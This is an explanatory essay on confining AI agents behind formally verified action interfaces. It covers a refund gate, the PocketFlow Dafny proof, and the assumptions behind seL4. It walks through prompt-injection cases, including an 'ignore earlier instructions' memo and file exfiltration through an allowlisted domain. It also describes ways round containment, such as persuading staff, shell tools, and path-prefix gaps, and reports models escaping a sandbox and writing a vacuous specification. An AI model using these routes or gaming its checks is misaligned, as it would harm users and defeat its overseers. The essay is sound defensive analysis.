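# Confining AI agents to well-modeled interfaces: what can be proved, and what is left outside the boundary

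## The proposal and the question about its boundary

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that every possible run of a system satisfies a precisely written condition, called a specification. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in increasing order. A verifier describes the program in a formal language and proves a theorem about all inputs, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone tries.

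Such a proof concerns a formal model, a mathematical description of the system and whatever the system touches. Every formal model leaves something out, and the system boundary is the line between what the model describes and what it omits. The location of this boundary matters little for the sorting program, because the processor outside it compares numbers reliably. It matters far more for an AI agent, a program in which a language model picks actions such as sending an email, running code or moving money, and ordinary software carries them out. What people want from an agent mostly concerns customers, prices and other companies' computers, which are hard to describe formally.

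Part of the difficulty is language. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, points out that "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and that even a seemingly plain word like "flight" can be unclear. For example, it is unclear whether a canceled flight is a flight, or whether a flight is still one flight if different planes fly its two legs. He adds that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. People are another difficulty. Van Lamsweerde explains in *From Worlds to Machines* that requirements engineers class people as "biddable", meaning that an engineer can write down what a driver or a clerk should do, but no machine can enforce it. Markets consist of people who watch one another, so an agent that trades on an accurate forecast may move prices enough to make the forecast wrong. Other software also changes without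 notice. Van Lamsweerde observes that in open systems, foreign components appear, disappear or evolve outside the machine's control, and he leaves open how engineers should bound the world in these systems.

Guaranteed Safe AI is a research program that aims to prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Its critics worry that nobody can prove anything useful about an agent working in the open world.

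### Narrowing the agent instead of modeling the world

One reply is that the world can't be modeled but doesn't need to be, because an agent affects it only through actions that the surrounding software carries out. Engineers can therefore define an action interface, a set of typed actions small enough to list on a page. Each action takes arguments of a declared kind, such as a dollar amount or an account number, and the software rejects any call that breaks a written rule. The engineers then prove that no sequence of calls leads to a forbidden state.

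The approach is attractive because the proof covers every output the language model could produce, so nobody has to interpret the model's internal workings, predict its plans or trust its training. The proof still holds if the company swaps in a much more capable model, or if an attacker hijacks the agent with instructions hidden in a document. Engineers also do not have to list the possible attacks, because a proof that the agent cannot reach a forbidden state rules out every attack that works by making the agent reach it, including attacks nobody has thought of.

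There is also a precedent in the computer itself. Its underlying physics is messy, Jackson notes, but its builders constructed it so carefully that programmers can rely on the formal description in the manual. We may be unsure whether one car hit another in a traffic incident, but we don't doubt whether a particular key was hit on a keyboard, because engineers designed the circuitry to remove the doubt. They made a piece of the world fit a formal model, which is easier than finding a formal model to fit the world. The proposal in the reply is to do the same for the places where an agent makes contact with things outside it.

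The Bosque project, which develops a programming language suited to automatic proof, has sketched this approach for payments. A transfer takes an amount in dollars, an account to pay from and a payee, and requires the amount to be above zero and at most $100. In the project's example, a user asks an agent to pay Tom half of a lunch bill, and Tom, as a joke, has written an instruction in the memo field to ignore earlier instructions and pay him $1,000. A check during the run would stop the transfer, and a symbolic checker, which reasons about all the values an amount could take, would find the fault before the run started. The project concedes that the agent could still send a small sum by mistake. PocketFlow, an agent framework with a safety proof that covers every model output, takes the same approach to agent software in general.

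### What a proof at the interface needs from the world

Requirements engineers, who work out what a piece of software is for before anyone writes it, met the boundary problem long before there were agents of this kind. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it its standard form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), a paper which, in Zave's own summary, shows that where requirements are concerned the environment is "the only thing". Their scheme has three parts. A requirement R is a condition that people want to be true in the world. A specification S is a condition on what the machine does at its interface with the world. Domain knowledge K is a set of statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The work is complete when R follows logically from the other two:

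K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right can be derived from what is on its left alone. Jackson writes E, for environment, where the 1997 paper has K. The scheme is now textbook material. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, defines domain knowledge as an "indicative" property, which describes the world as it is without or in spite of the machine, and a requirement as an "optative" property, which expresses a wish. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the scheme as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. An environment assumption is a statement in K that a proof depends on but does not establish.

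*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the role of K with a zoo turnstile that has a coin slot. The zoo's managers require that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer cannot detect an entry or make anyone pay. It receives a signal when a visitor drops a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Knowledge of turnstiles connects these signals to the requirement. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The computer can therefore meet the requirement by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, provided it locks quickly enough after each push. The two facts about turnstiles belong to K, and observation could refute either of them. For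 example, two pushes with no entry between them would show that pushes and entries do not always alternate.

Jackson and Zave also give three tests for whether a requirement can serve as a specification. The machine must take part in every event the requirement mentions, it must control every event the requirement restricts, and the restriction must depend only on what has already happened. "Do not allow this payment if 20 have gone out today" passes all three tests. "Entries never exceed payments" fails because the machine takes no part in entries, so the engineer needs K to get from this requirement to a specification.

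### A refund agent, worked through

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads complaints, writes replies and can request a payment. A short program, the gate, sits between the agent and the payment service. It allows payments of at most $100 each and at most 20 a day, and refuses every other request. Let n be the number of payments so far today and let h = 2000 − (total paid today), the money still available. The claim is that h ≥ 0 at every moment, whatever the agent outputs.

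The tool for proving claims of this sort is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that the system never leaves the set of states that have it. An invariant spares the prover from following the endless variety of possible days: it is enough to check the start and then each kind of step once. As it happens, h ≥ 0 does not pass the step check unaided. Imagine a state in which $1,950 has gone out in ten payments. The gate would allow another $100, and h would fall from 50 to −50. Such a state cannot arise, since ten payments come to at most $1,000, but the proof has to exclude it, and for that the invariant must mention n:

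h ≥ 100 × (20 − n), with n ≤ 20

At the start of the day h is 2,000 and n is 0, so both sides equal 2,000. If the gate refuses a request, h and n stay the same. If it allows a payment, then n was below 20 and the amount was at most $100. The left side therefore falls by at most 100 while the right side falls by exactly 100, so the inequality still holds, and n rises to at most 20. Since n never exceeds 20, the right side is never negative, so h is never negative either.

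In this argument, the agent is only the source of a requested amount, and the argument holds for any amount. The same limit applies whether a language model asks for a million dollars, sends ten thousand requests in a minute, or obeys an instruction that a customer planted in a complaint.

The shop's requirement goes further than S, because it limits the money that actually leaves to $2,000 per day, and h is only a number in the gate's memory. Jackson gives a parallel example about a warehouse. Subtracting all recorded dispatches of widgets from all recorded deliveries gives the stock that ought to be there. Concluding that the actual stock matches this figure requires a separate assumption about the world, that no widgets are stolen, evaporate or appear spontaneously. The shop must similarly assume that the payment service can be reached only through the gate and pays out only on requests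 the gate has allowed. This is an instance of effect exclusivity, the assumption that every outside effect of the agent passes through the modeled interface. It fails if the agent also has a tool that runs code on a computer holding the payment password.

K needs two more statements. One is that the service pays each allowed request once, in the stated amount. A service that retries after a dropped connection and pays twice could send out $4,000 while h is zero. The other is that the gate and the shop define a day the same way. If the counters reset at midnight, 20 payments just before and 20 just after would send out $4,000 within minutes, which meets a limit per calendar day but breaches a limit on any 24 hours. The requirement follows from all three statements together.

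The gate also has to run as its formal model describes. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not check but that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. Here it includes the operating system, the clock and the database that stores n. If two requests arrive together and the gate reads n for both before updating it, the gate can allow a 21st payment. This never happens in a formal model that handles requests one at a time. Engineers know how to look for such faults and for stray passwords. They can list every credential that the payment service accepts and every person and program that holds one, and then compare the gate's total with the bank statement.

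Another requirement on the same agent is that no customer is misled about what they are owed. The agent's replies cross the interface as text. The gate can check a reply's recipient and length, but whether the reply misleads depends on what the customer bought, what they already believe and how they interpret the words. Truthfulness is a content-level property, one that concerns what an output means to its reader rather than its type or destination. By Jackson and Zave's tests it cannot appear in the specification, because the machine takes no part in a customer's understanding of an email. To derive the requirement, K would have to include a theory of what a customer with a given history will believe after reading a given reply, and nobody has such a theory that would support a proof.

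Payments can also mislead, even when h is at least zero at every step. If the shop owes a customer $250, the customer might receive $100, the most the gate allows, with a note that the refund is complete, and may well think the matter is settled.

The shop could narrow the interface further by letting the agent send only one sentence, "We have refunded $X of the $Y we owe you", with both figures copied from the accounts. K would then only need to state that the accounts record the debt correctly and that customers understand the sentence. This is a large gain, but the agent could no longer answer questions. The gate also cannot ensure that customers get refunds. An agent that never pays anyone stays within the $2,000 limit, and the gate can block a payment but cannot make one that the agent never requests. So "every customer with a valid claim gets a refund" still depends on the language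 model as much as it did before.

### Whether the problem has only moved

An opponent of the reply will say that the refund example shows the modeling problem has only moved from the agent's surroundings into K, where it is just as hard and easier to overlook. This objection has some force, because for any S and R one can choose a K that makes the derivation go through, for example by adding the premise "if S holds, then R holds". The proof is then valid and takes one line. Jackson guards against this by insisting on an entailment. He remarks that the implication from K and S to R would be one more assertion about the environment, whereas the aim is to deduce R with no further knowledge of it. Van Lamsweerde adds the condition that the statements be consistent with each other, since anything follows from a K that contradicts itself.

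A valid derivation is thus only as reliable as its premises, and premises about the physical world have failed in practice. Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, cites an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic may have relied on the premise that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the tires skim over standing water. His own running example is a car that releases its handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the premise that this means the driver wants to start. On a hot day, the air conditioner also raises the motor speed. In both cases, harm can occur even if the software meets its specification.

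The objection establishes that something always remains in K. It does not establish that the same amount remains. "Only the gate holds the payment password" is a claim about the world, and so is "customers will not misread this email", but a competent administrator can settle the claim about the password in an afternoon. How much an interface takes off the modeling problem therefore depends on the case, and three questions bring it out:

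1. What does the proof establish inside the system boundary?
2. What must be true outside it, and can anyone check that?
3. Can the agent's own outputs make the assumption false?

The theorem about the gate bounds a sum of money. Anyone who reports it as a proof that the agent treats customers safely has replaced the hard requirement with a different one. Asking what the proof establishes guards against this mistake.

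Checking the assumptions requires a method and people who know the relevant part of the world. Van Lamsweerde recommends supposing an assumption false and searching for the conditions that would make it false, down to causes whose likelihood and severity a domain expert can judge. This search reveals the air conditioner. The check must also measure the right thing. Jackson recounts that at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve. A shop that audits its gate by reading the gate's own log would make a similar mistake.

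The question about the agent's outputs has less precedent in ordinary software, though Jackson comes close to it. He writes that running a new system can change its surroundings in ways that are very hard to predict, notably traffic patterns and human habits, and that engineers who fail to predict these changes are left with false assumptions. A lift or a turnstile changes habits slowly and by accident, whereas people and programs act at once on the messages and code an agent writes. A downstream effect is a change that an output causes after it has crossed the interface, and it can make the proof's premises false. Suppose the refund agent is allowed to write to the shop's staff, and it tells a clerk, "The system is down, please pay this customer $500 by hand." If the clerk does so, the gate has worked perfectly and h is untouched, but the agent has caused a payment that didn't go through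 the gate. The approval rule in Bosque's design has the same problem. A payment above the limit may go ahead if the user has explicitly approved it, and the runtime can verify that approval, but the user may have relied on the agent's account of what the payment was for.

In a real reduction, R is still what people originally wanted, and the claims left in K can be checked without a theory of people, markets or other companies' software, and their truth doesn't depend on what the agent outputs. The shop achieves this for the $2,000 limit if it sends the clerk's payments through the same gate, because the total then stays within the limit whatever the agent writes to the clerk. Relocation rewords the claim that made the world hard to model and leaves it in K, for example as "staff will recognize an improper request" or "customers read replies carefully". One interface can do both. The refund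 gate reduces the problem of limiting the shop's losses to a few checkable facts about passwords and payment software, but leaves the problem of misled customers unchanged.

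## PocketFlow: an agent framework proved safe for every model output

The refund gate covers only one kind of payment. Most agents run on a more general agent framework, which sends the language model its instructions, reads the reply, carries out the action it requests and returns the result for the next round. Because the agent acts through this loop, a proof about the loop can hold for whatever the model chooses to do in it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives such a proof for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. They believe it is the first deductive verification of an agent framework, meaning the first by logical proof about the framework itself.

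In PocketFlow, a developer describes an agent as a graph. Each node is a step, such as asking the model what to do next or reading a file. When a node finishes, it returns a label, and PocketFlow's main loop follows the edge with that label to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar core loop and many more features.

### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

The proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks mathematical claims about programs. A Dafny programmer can declare a method without a body, giving only the type of value it returns. The verifier then accepts a claim about the rest of the program only if the claim holds for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The PocketFlow proof treats the language model as a method of this kind that returns a value of type Action, so the proof does not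 depend on the model's weights, training or prompts.

The framework's action interface is the type Action, which in the main example has four variants, for actions such as reading a file and calling a tool. The proof covers every sequence of these actions, including one from a model that behaves well for a thousand steps and then acts against its user. It also covers a model that picks actions at random, because each run of that model produces one of these sequences.

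A real language model produces text, however, and a separate program called a parser converts the text into an Action. The proof starts after this conversion. The abstract in ICML's listing of *Containment Verification* describes enforcement for "every possible AI output", but Moon and Varshney's narrower wording in the current paper, "every typed action value the AI can emit", is accurate. If an application shows the model's raw reply to a user, for example, the text never becomes an Action, and the theorem does not apply to it.

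### Boundary events and the policy

The proof distinguishes what the model requests from what the framework does about it. The request is the action. The framework's response is a boundary event, a formal record of the step's effect on the world outside, such as reading one particular file. When the framework refuses a request, the step has an event that stands for no effect. A policy is a condition

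Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state s before the step, the action a, the event e and the state s′ after it. Since the condition applies to the event, it restricts what the framework does, and a tidy log would not be enough to satisfy it. Moon and Varshney call a safety property "boundary-enforceable" if it can take this form.

The PocketFlow policy has three rules:

1. The framework reads a file only if its path is under the workspace root, the folder that the operator assigns to the agent.
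2. It calls a tool only if the tool is on the allowlist, a fixed list of approved tools.
3. It takes a step only while the number of steps so far is within a fixed limit.

Suppose the workspace root is /work, the allowlist contains a search tool and an upload tool, and the limit is 50 steps. The agent asks to read /work/report.txt. The path is under the root, so the framework reads the file, emits a read event and adds the path to its record of files read. The agent then asks to read /etc/passwd, a system file that lists the computer's user accounts. This path is outside the root, so the framework emits the no-effect event and leaves the record unchanged.

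Now suppose an attacker has hidden instructions in report.txt. The agent follows them, reads /work/customers.csv and calls the upload tool to send the contents to the attacker's account. The policy permits both steps because the file is under the root and the upload tool is on the allowlist. The rule about tools checks only the allowlist, so it doesn't restrict where the upload goes.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a very similar real case. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, runs inside a virtual machine that can send data only to approved internet domains. One of these is Anthropic's own, because the product must call the company's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them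 to Anthropic's file service with that key, which put them in the attacker's account. The software that checked outgoing traffic let the upload through because the domain was approved. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants the agent every function reachable through it, including functions nobody had in mind when they approved it.

Cowork has no proof like PocketFlow's, but one would not have helped, because no rule was broken. A better rule was needed, and Anthropic's fix was to let a request through only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. This is a condition on an argument of the action, so it is boundary-enforceable, and engineers could add an equivalent to the PocketFlow policy and prove it. Moon and Varshney call this kind of defect, where the policy does not capture what people intended, a property-completeness gap.

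Even the rule about file paths may have such a gap. In the final theorem, the rule applies a test named StartsWith to the recorded path and the workspace root. If this test simply compares text and the root is /work, then /work-private/keys.txt passes, although the file is in a different folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes this mistake in a file server for AI agents, which could give access to unintended files when their paths began with the name of an allowed directory. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location, can also lead out of the workspace, and Anthropic warns that software must follow links before it checks a path. An agent with a tool for creating links could make one itself. The theorem would remain true in all these cases, since the recorded path does start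 with /work, but people who rely on it believe that the file is inside the workspace.

### Carrying safety from a simple system to a complicated one

The policy is easy to state, but the framework that must obey it is complicated, so Moon and Varshney describe two systems. The abstract system M is a simple specification of safe behavior at the boundary, with lists of the files read and the tools called, and a step counter. The concrete system I models the actual loop, including the history of past steps and whether the loop has halted. They prove M safe for every sequence of actions, then prove that I never does anything at the boundary that M could not also do, a relation called refinement.

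Proving M safe takes the same kind of argument as the refund gate. The three properties (all recorded paths under the root, all recorded tool calls on the allowlist, counter within its limit) hold at the start, and each possible step preserves them. Refinement needs more. It requires a relation R that pairs states of M with states of I, and a relation Q that does the same for events, such that three conditions hold:

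- **Initial state.** R pairs the starting state of M with the starting state of I.
- **Step simulation.** Take any paired states, and let I make a step under some action a, with event e. Then M can make a step under the same action a, with an event that Q pairs with e, and R pairs the two resulting states.
- **Preservation of safety.** If the step of M satisfies the policy for M, then the matching step of I satisfies the policy for I.

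Step simulation rules out a framework that opens the requested file before checking its path. If the agent asks for /etc/passwd, the concrete system emits an event for reading that file. The abstract system has no such step, so the simulation fails and Dafny rejects the proof. The condition on safety rules out a Q that pairs every forbidden read in I with "nothing happened" in M. Simulation could succeed with such a Q, but the implication would fail because M's step would satisfy its policy while I's would not.

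The proof is by induction over the run. Any model driving the concrete system I produces a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The starting states of I and M are paired. When I takes a step on a₀, step simulation guarantees that M has a matching step on a₀. The new states are again paired, so the same reasoning applies to a₁ and every later action. This builds a run of M with exactly the actions that the model chose. M is safe for all sequences of actions, so this run is safe, and the preservation condition carries the safety of each step back to I. The only fact the proof uses about the model is that each of its outputs is an Action, so the theorem holds for a model of any capability or intention.

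Dafny checks the induction as well as the conditions. Like the refund proof, the PocketFlow proof needs an invariant that includes more than the safety rules, such as a clause stating that the length of the history agrees with the step counter.

### Four runs of an automated prover

People used to write specifications and refinement proofs like these by hand, which limited how much software they could verify. Moon and Varshney had language models write them instead. Their pipeline, itself a PocketFlow agent, takes the source file of one workflow and produces a Dafny proof for each path through the graph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code and helps write the specifications, and Claude Opus 4.7 does most of the writing and reasoning. When Dafny rejects a proof, the pipeline categorizes the failure and tries a repair, which is allowed to change only the proof file.

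The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template for the property, but no code. Moon and Varshney call this restriction an information barrier. A language model that sees the code might write a property that only restates what the code does, and that property would hold whether or not the code is safe. To measure the barrier's effect, Moon and Varshney also built a version of the pipeline without it.

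They ran the pipeline four times across two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also used Dafny's compiler to translate the verified program into Python. When they gave the Python program mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

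These results show that automated tools can produce a proof of this kind for a small framework using a few million tokens. The trials did not include an attack by a capable model on the deployed system. They also did not measure how much useful work an agent can do behind the four-variant interface, which matters to anyone deciding whether to accept its limits.

### A safety rule that applied to nothing

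A language model can safely write proofs because a proof checker rejects invalid ones, but the checker does not catch errors in a specification the model writes. The document-retrieval workflow is an example.

The sensitive act in this workflow is opening a document. The code keeps one list of the documents the agent has opened and another of those it may open. The pipeline's template had fields for file reads and tool calls but none for documents. With the barrier in place, the language model could not detect this mismatch, and it used the tool-call fields to represent documents. The resulting rule, "every tool call is on the tool allowlist", used the wrong names but correctly required every opened document to be on the document allowlist.

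Without the barrier, the language model had access to the code, identified that the template had no field for documents, and left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. The list is therefore always empty, which makes any statement about all its items vacuously true. Dafny verified that every tool call was on the allowlist, but an agent that opened forbidden documents would also satisfy this rule, because the list would not record those calls.

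Moon and Varshney had put three quality gates in the pipeline to catch bad specifications, and this one passed all three:

- The first gate checks that the Dafny files parse and that their types agree.
- The second strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs, then requires verification to fail. If it still succeeded, the theorem would demand nothing.
- The third plants a plausible error in the proof file and again requires verification to fail.

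The sabotage made verification fail because it broke the parts of the proof about the loop's general bookkeeping. The empty rule is trivial to prove in both the sabotaged and intact versions, so its emptiness did not affect the result.

Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. Another way to expose the problem is to test the rules on a deliberately unsafe example. *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in another system where language models write specifications and proofs in Dafny. It tests each set of formal rules on three safe and three unsafe programs, and accepts the rules only if all the safe programs verify and all the unsafe ones fail. A retrieval agent that opens a forbidden document would have verified under the empty rule, which would have revealed the flaw. A person reading the generated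 file could also have found the flaw, because the language model had left a comment there noting that this workflow had no allowlist check for tools.

The trials covered only two workflows, so they cannot show how often this happens or whether the barrier reliably prevents it. The risk is general, though. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) warns that an agent may modify a specification to get the verification result it wants. The retrieval workflow shows that the same harm can occur without anyone weakening an existing rule, because a rule can be empty from the start even if its name suggests protection.

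### What remains to be trusted

The trusted base that Moon and Varshney list contains the boundary policy, the relations that connect the abstract system with the concrete one, the parser and the small pieces of code that deliver actions to the verified loop, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the link between modeled events and real effects. The language model that produces the actions is not on the list. But the trusted base still depends on language models, because the pipeline used them to write the relations and the abstract policy, which is how the empty rule got in.

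The code around the verified loop deserves attention because people write it by hand. According to Dafny's reference manual, Dafny does not generate the code that connects a verified program to ordinary software. In PocketFlow, this code is short enough for a reviewer to read.

The theorem covers the concrete system, a formal model of the loop, and does not directly cover the running Python program. The model leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels (leaks through, for example, how long an operation takes) and hardware faults. Concurrency is a practical concern for agents. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, not including PocketFlow, and found that their stop controls did not reliably hold back effects. In the five that ask a person for approval before an action, another action in the same step could run while approval was pending. For example, the agent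 might send an email while the operator was still deciding whether to stop the run.

The largest assumption in PocketFlow's trusted base is effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect appears as a boundary event. Without it, the theorem about events does not establish what the agent can do to the outside world. The assumption fails if a tool's code opens its own network connection, if the agent can reach the file system by some other means, or if an attacker exploits a fault in the operating system. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary program take full control of the machine and went undetected for nearly a decade. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can touch, to limit the damage if something bypasses the interface.

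Other verified designs depend on the same assumption, stated differently. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), whose safety proof is also an induction over the agent's run, assumes that the model cannot access the component that checks its actions. Khan built a gate that holds effects until someone decides on them, and he requires "complete mediation", meaning that every path to a side effect goes through the gate. The operating-system kernel enforces this for network traffic, but shared files and communication between programs on the same machine need further restrictions that the gate does not provide. His work suggests that engineers can establish effect exclusivity one channel at a time with ordinary security tools, but that they have to know all the channels.

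By design, the theorem does not cover content-level properties such as truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation. For these, Moon and Varshney refer readers to methods that work on the model itself. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026), which presents a design without a mechanized proof, makes the same division. It treats structural integrity as verifiable and leaves semantic risk to the model.

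A proof can cover some aspects of an action and leave out others. For example, a policy can refuse any email that contains a 16-digit number, which would stop the simplest way of leaking a credit card number. But an agent could spell out the digits in words or split them between two messages. The proof that no email contains a 16-digit number would still hold, even though the card number had leaked. Any rule about text has this weakness if the goal is to control what the reader learns.

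### Narrow interfaces and general ones

The strength of the guarantee depends on which actions the framework includes. Moon and Varshney warn that a framework with a general shell action, which runs any command on the computer, "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". In the /work example, if the allowlist included a shell tool, the agent could run a command that prints /etc/passwd. The framework would emit an event for an approved tool call, which the policy permits. It would emit no read event, so the rule about reads would not apply, and the agent would obtain the file that the framework refused earlier. Either the printed file is an outside effect with no event of its own, and effect exclusivity is false, or the shell call's event represents everything the command did, and the policy permits anything a command can do.

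Agents that write software need a shell, so a developer can't simply leave it out. Anthropic says that coding agents are of limited use without access to files, a shell and the network. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore has a shell and runs it in a sandbox that allows writing only inside the workspace and blocks the network by default. The protection then comes from the operating system, and the typed interface adds little.

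The other option is to keep the powerful actions and model what they do. Wu and colleagues tried this with 100 short Python programs that run operating-system commands. Language models wrote formal descriptions of the relevant functions, people audited a sample of them, and the system produced a Dafny safety proof for all 100 programs. Independent security tests then found faults in 18 of the programs, concentrated in privileged access and concurrency, whose effects the formal descriptions only partly covered. Every verified program passed the independent tests in two other sets, 100 programs for graphics processors and 20 tasks for a simulated robot arm, where the formal rules already included the properties that the tests measured.

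So modeling becomes difficult again as the interface grows. The formal description of four simple actions takes a page, which a person can read. A description of a shell must cover the operating system and every program installed on it, and nearly one in five of the programs that Wu and colleagues proved safe had a problem in the part the proofs did not cover. Moon and Varshney accept this consequence and describe the choice of interface as an "opinionated and visible stance" on what agents may do. They consider its visibility an advantage over training, whose effects are hard to inspect. They have not yet shown that the method works on frameworks with dozens of action types, which they name as the next engineering test.

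### Whether the assumption survives better models

According to the announcement of Moon's talk on *Containment Verification* for Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, the proof applies to a system that is "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". In the paper, Moon and Varshney argue that safety training and monitoring of a model's written reasoning depend on assumptions about the model that get harder to verify as models improve. For example, a model might learn to behave well only when it detects a test. Their own proof still leaves one assumption, that the formal specification corresponds to the deployed software, which they call "a property of deterministic code that does not weaken with model capability".

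This is right about the assumption itself. Whether the path check handles /work-private correctly is a fact about the code, and replacing the model does not change it. Engineers who find the fault can fix it, and the fix holds against every later model. But the chance of harm also depends on whether the agent finds and uses the fault:

P(breach) = P(gap exists) × P(agent uses the gap | gap exists)

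Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that their verified framework has an exploitable gap. If a weak model would find and use such a gap one time in a hundred, the chance of a breach is 0.05%. If a much stronger model would do so nine times in ten, the chance is 4.5%, which is ninety times higher even though the gap is no more likely to exist. With the theorem, the risk of a breach cannot exceed 5% however capable the model becomes, a valuable limit that methods relying on the model's good behavior don't provide. But because the risk can rise with the model's capability, a deployment's safe record with today's model is weak evidence about tomorrow's.

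The second factor seems to rise with capability. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task; a weaker model might have given up.

The first factor is not always independent of the agent either. The refund agent could undermine effect exclusivity by sending a message to a clerk, and a PocketFlow agent could do so by writing a script that an administrator runs. The assumption is a property of code as long as the agent cannot influence the code, the permissions or the people who manage them. An operator can protect the code and permissions by making the deployment unchangeable from inside. The people are harder to protect, and a better model is likely to be more persuasive.

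Operators also widen the interface as models improve, because a capable agent is more useful with more access. Anthropic writes that twelve months earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. The PocketFlow theorem remains true as the interface grows, but it covers only four actions. For each new action, somebody has to write a rule, prove it and check that no new channel bypasses it. Nobody has yet written a rule that covers what shell commands do.

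## Verified software in use: the seL4 kernel and three distributed systems

The PocketFlow proof is new, and nobody has years of experience with an agent framework that has such a proof. Other software has had proofs for much longer, and people have deployed it, attacked it and searched it for faults. Its history shows where failures occur when the code inside the system boundary has a proof.

The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can corrupt everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that device drivers, file systems and similar services run outside it as ordinary programs. Its code, about 10,000 lines of C, runs threads, manages memory and passes messages between programs. The seL4 project lists uses in cars, aircraft, infrastructure and defense.

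### What the seL4 proofs establish

The main theorem, which the developers proved in 2009, is functional correctness: the C code does only what a formal specification of the kernel allows. The proof links three descriptions of the kernel (Klein et al., 2010, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*). An abstract specification states what each operation does, an executable specification fixes how the operation works, and the C code is the implementation. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, the executable specification requires a particular priority order, and the C code maintains the queues. The developers used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, with the same kind of step-by-step simulation as in Moon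 and Varshney's proof.

The seL4 proof also treats the programs that run on the kernel much as the PocketFlow proof treats the language model. In the proof, a program may change the memory it has access to in any way at any step, so the theorem covers malicious and buggy programs as well as harmless ones.

While proving that the C code matched the executable specification, the developers found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been caught by other methods, including testing. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 for general tools and frameworks, whereas designing, writing and testing the kernel took about 2.5 person-years.

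Later proofs build on functional correctness. The integrity theorem states that a program can modify data only if the access policy permits it, whatever the program does. For programs on one computer, this theorem establishes much of the effect exclusivity that PocketFlow has to assume. A confidentiality theorem states that no program can learn about another without permission. These theorems hold only for some kernel versions and processors.

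### What the proofs assume

The project publishes its environment assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- **Hardware.** The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Hardware management.** The assembly code correctly handles the caches and the processor's store of recent address translations, and neither affects what the kernel does.
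- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a consistent starting state.
- **Virtual memory.** The mechanism that keeps programs' memory apart also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers proved conditions under which this does no harm, but Isabelle does not check that their list of conditions is complete.
- **Direct memory access.** Devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards do, are absent or behave properly.
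- **Information channels.** The hardware model contains every channel through which secrets could leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, and the project states openly that it is false.

The developers also assume that the logic behind Isabelle is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. They consider an error in either much less likely than a false assumption about the machine.

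In 2010 the list also included the C compiler, which translates C into machine code. The developers later removed it for the processors that support what they call binary verification. An automatic tool proves that the machine code of a particular compiled kernel does what the C code does, without proving the compiler itself correct. This requires some trust in the solvers that the tool uses, which the project considers less trustworthy than Isabelle.

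seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels. Measuring how long one program's operations take can reveal something about another program, because the second may have pushed the first program's data out of a cache they share. The hardware model does not include these timings, so the theorem holds even though the leak remains.

A model can also omit something that nobody has noticed. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) describe such a case in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*. The team behind the confidentiality proof warned that a future processor might have registers that the kernel never read. The kernel might then fail to clear them when it switched between programs, and one program could use them to signal to another. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the ARMv6 processor, for which the developers had already verified seL4. The processor keeps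 a small piece of state for coordinating memory access, which one program could set and the next could test. The kernel did not use this state, so the model did not include it. The team then examined a detailed model of the ARM instruction set for similar omissions.

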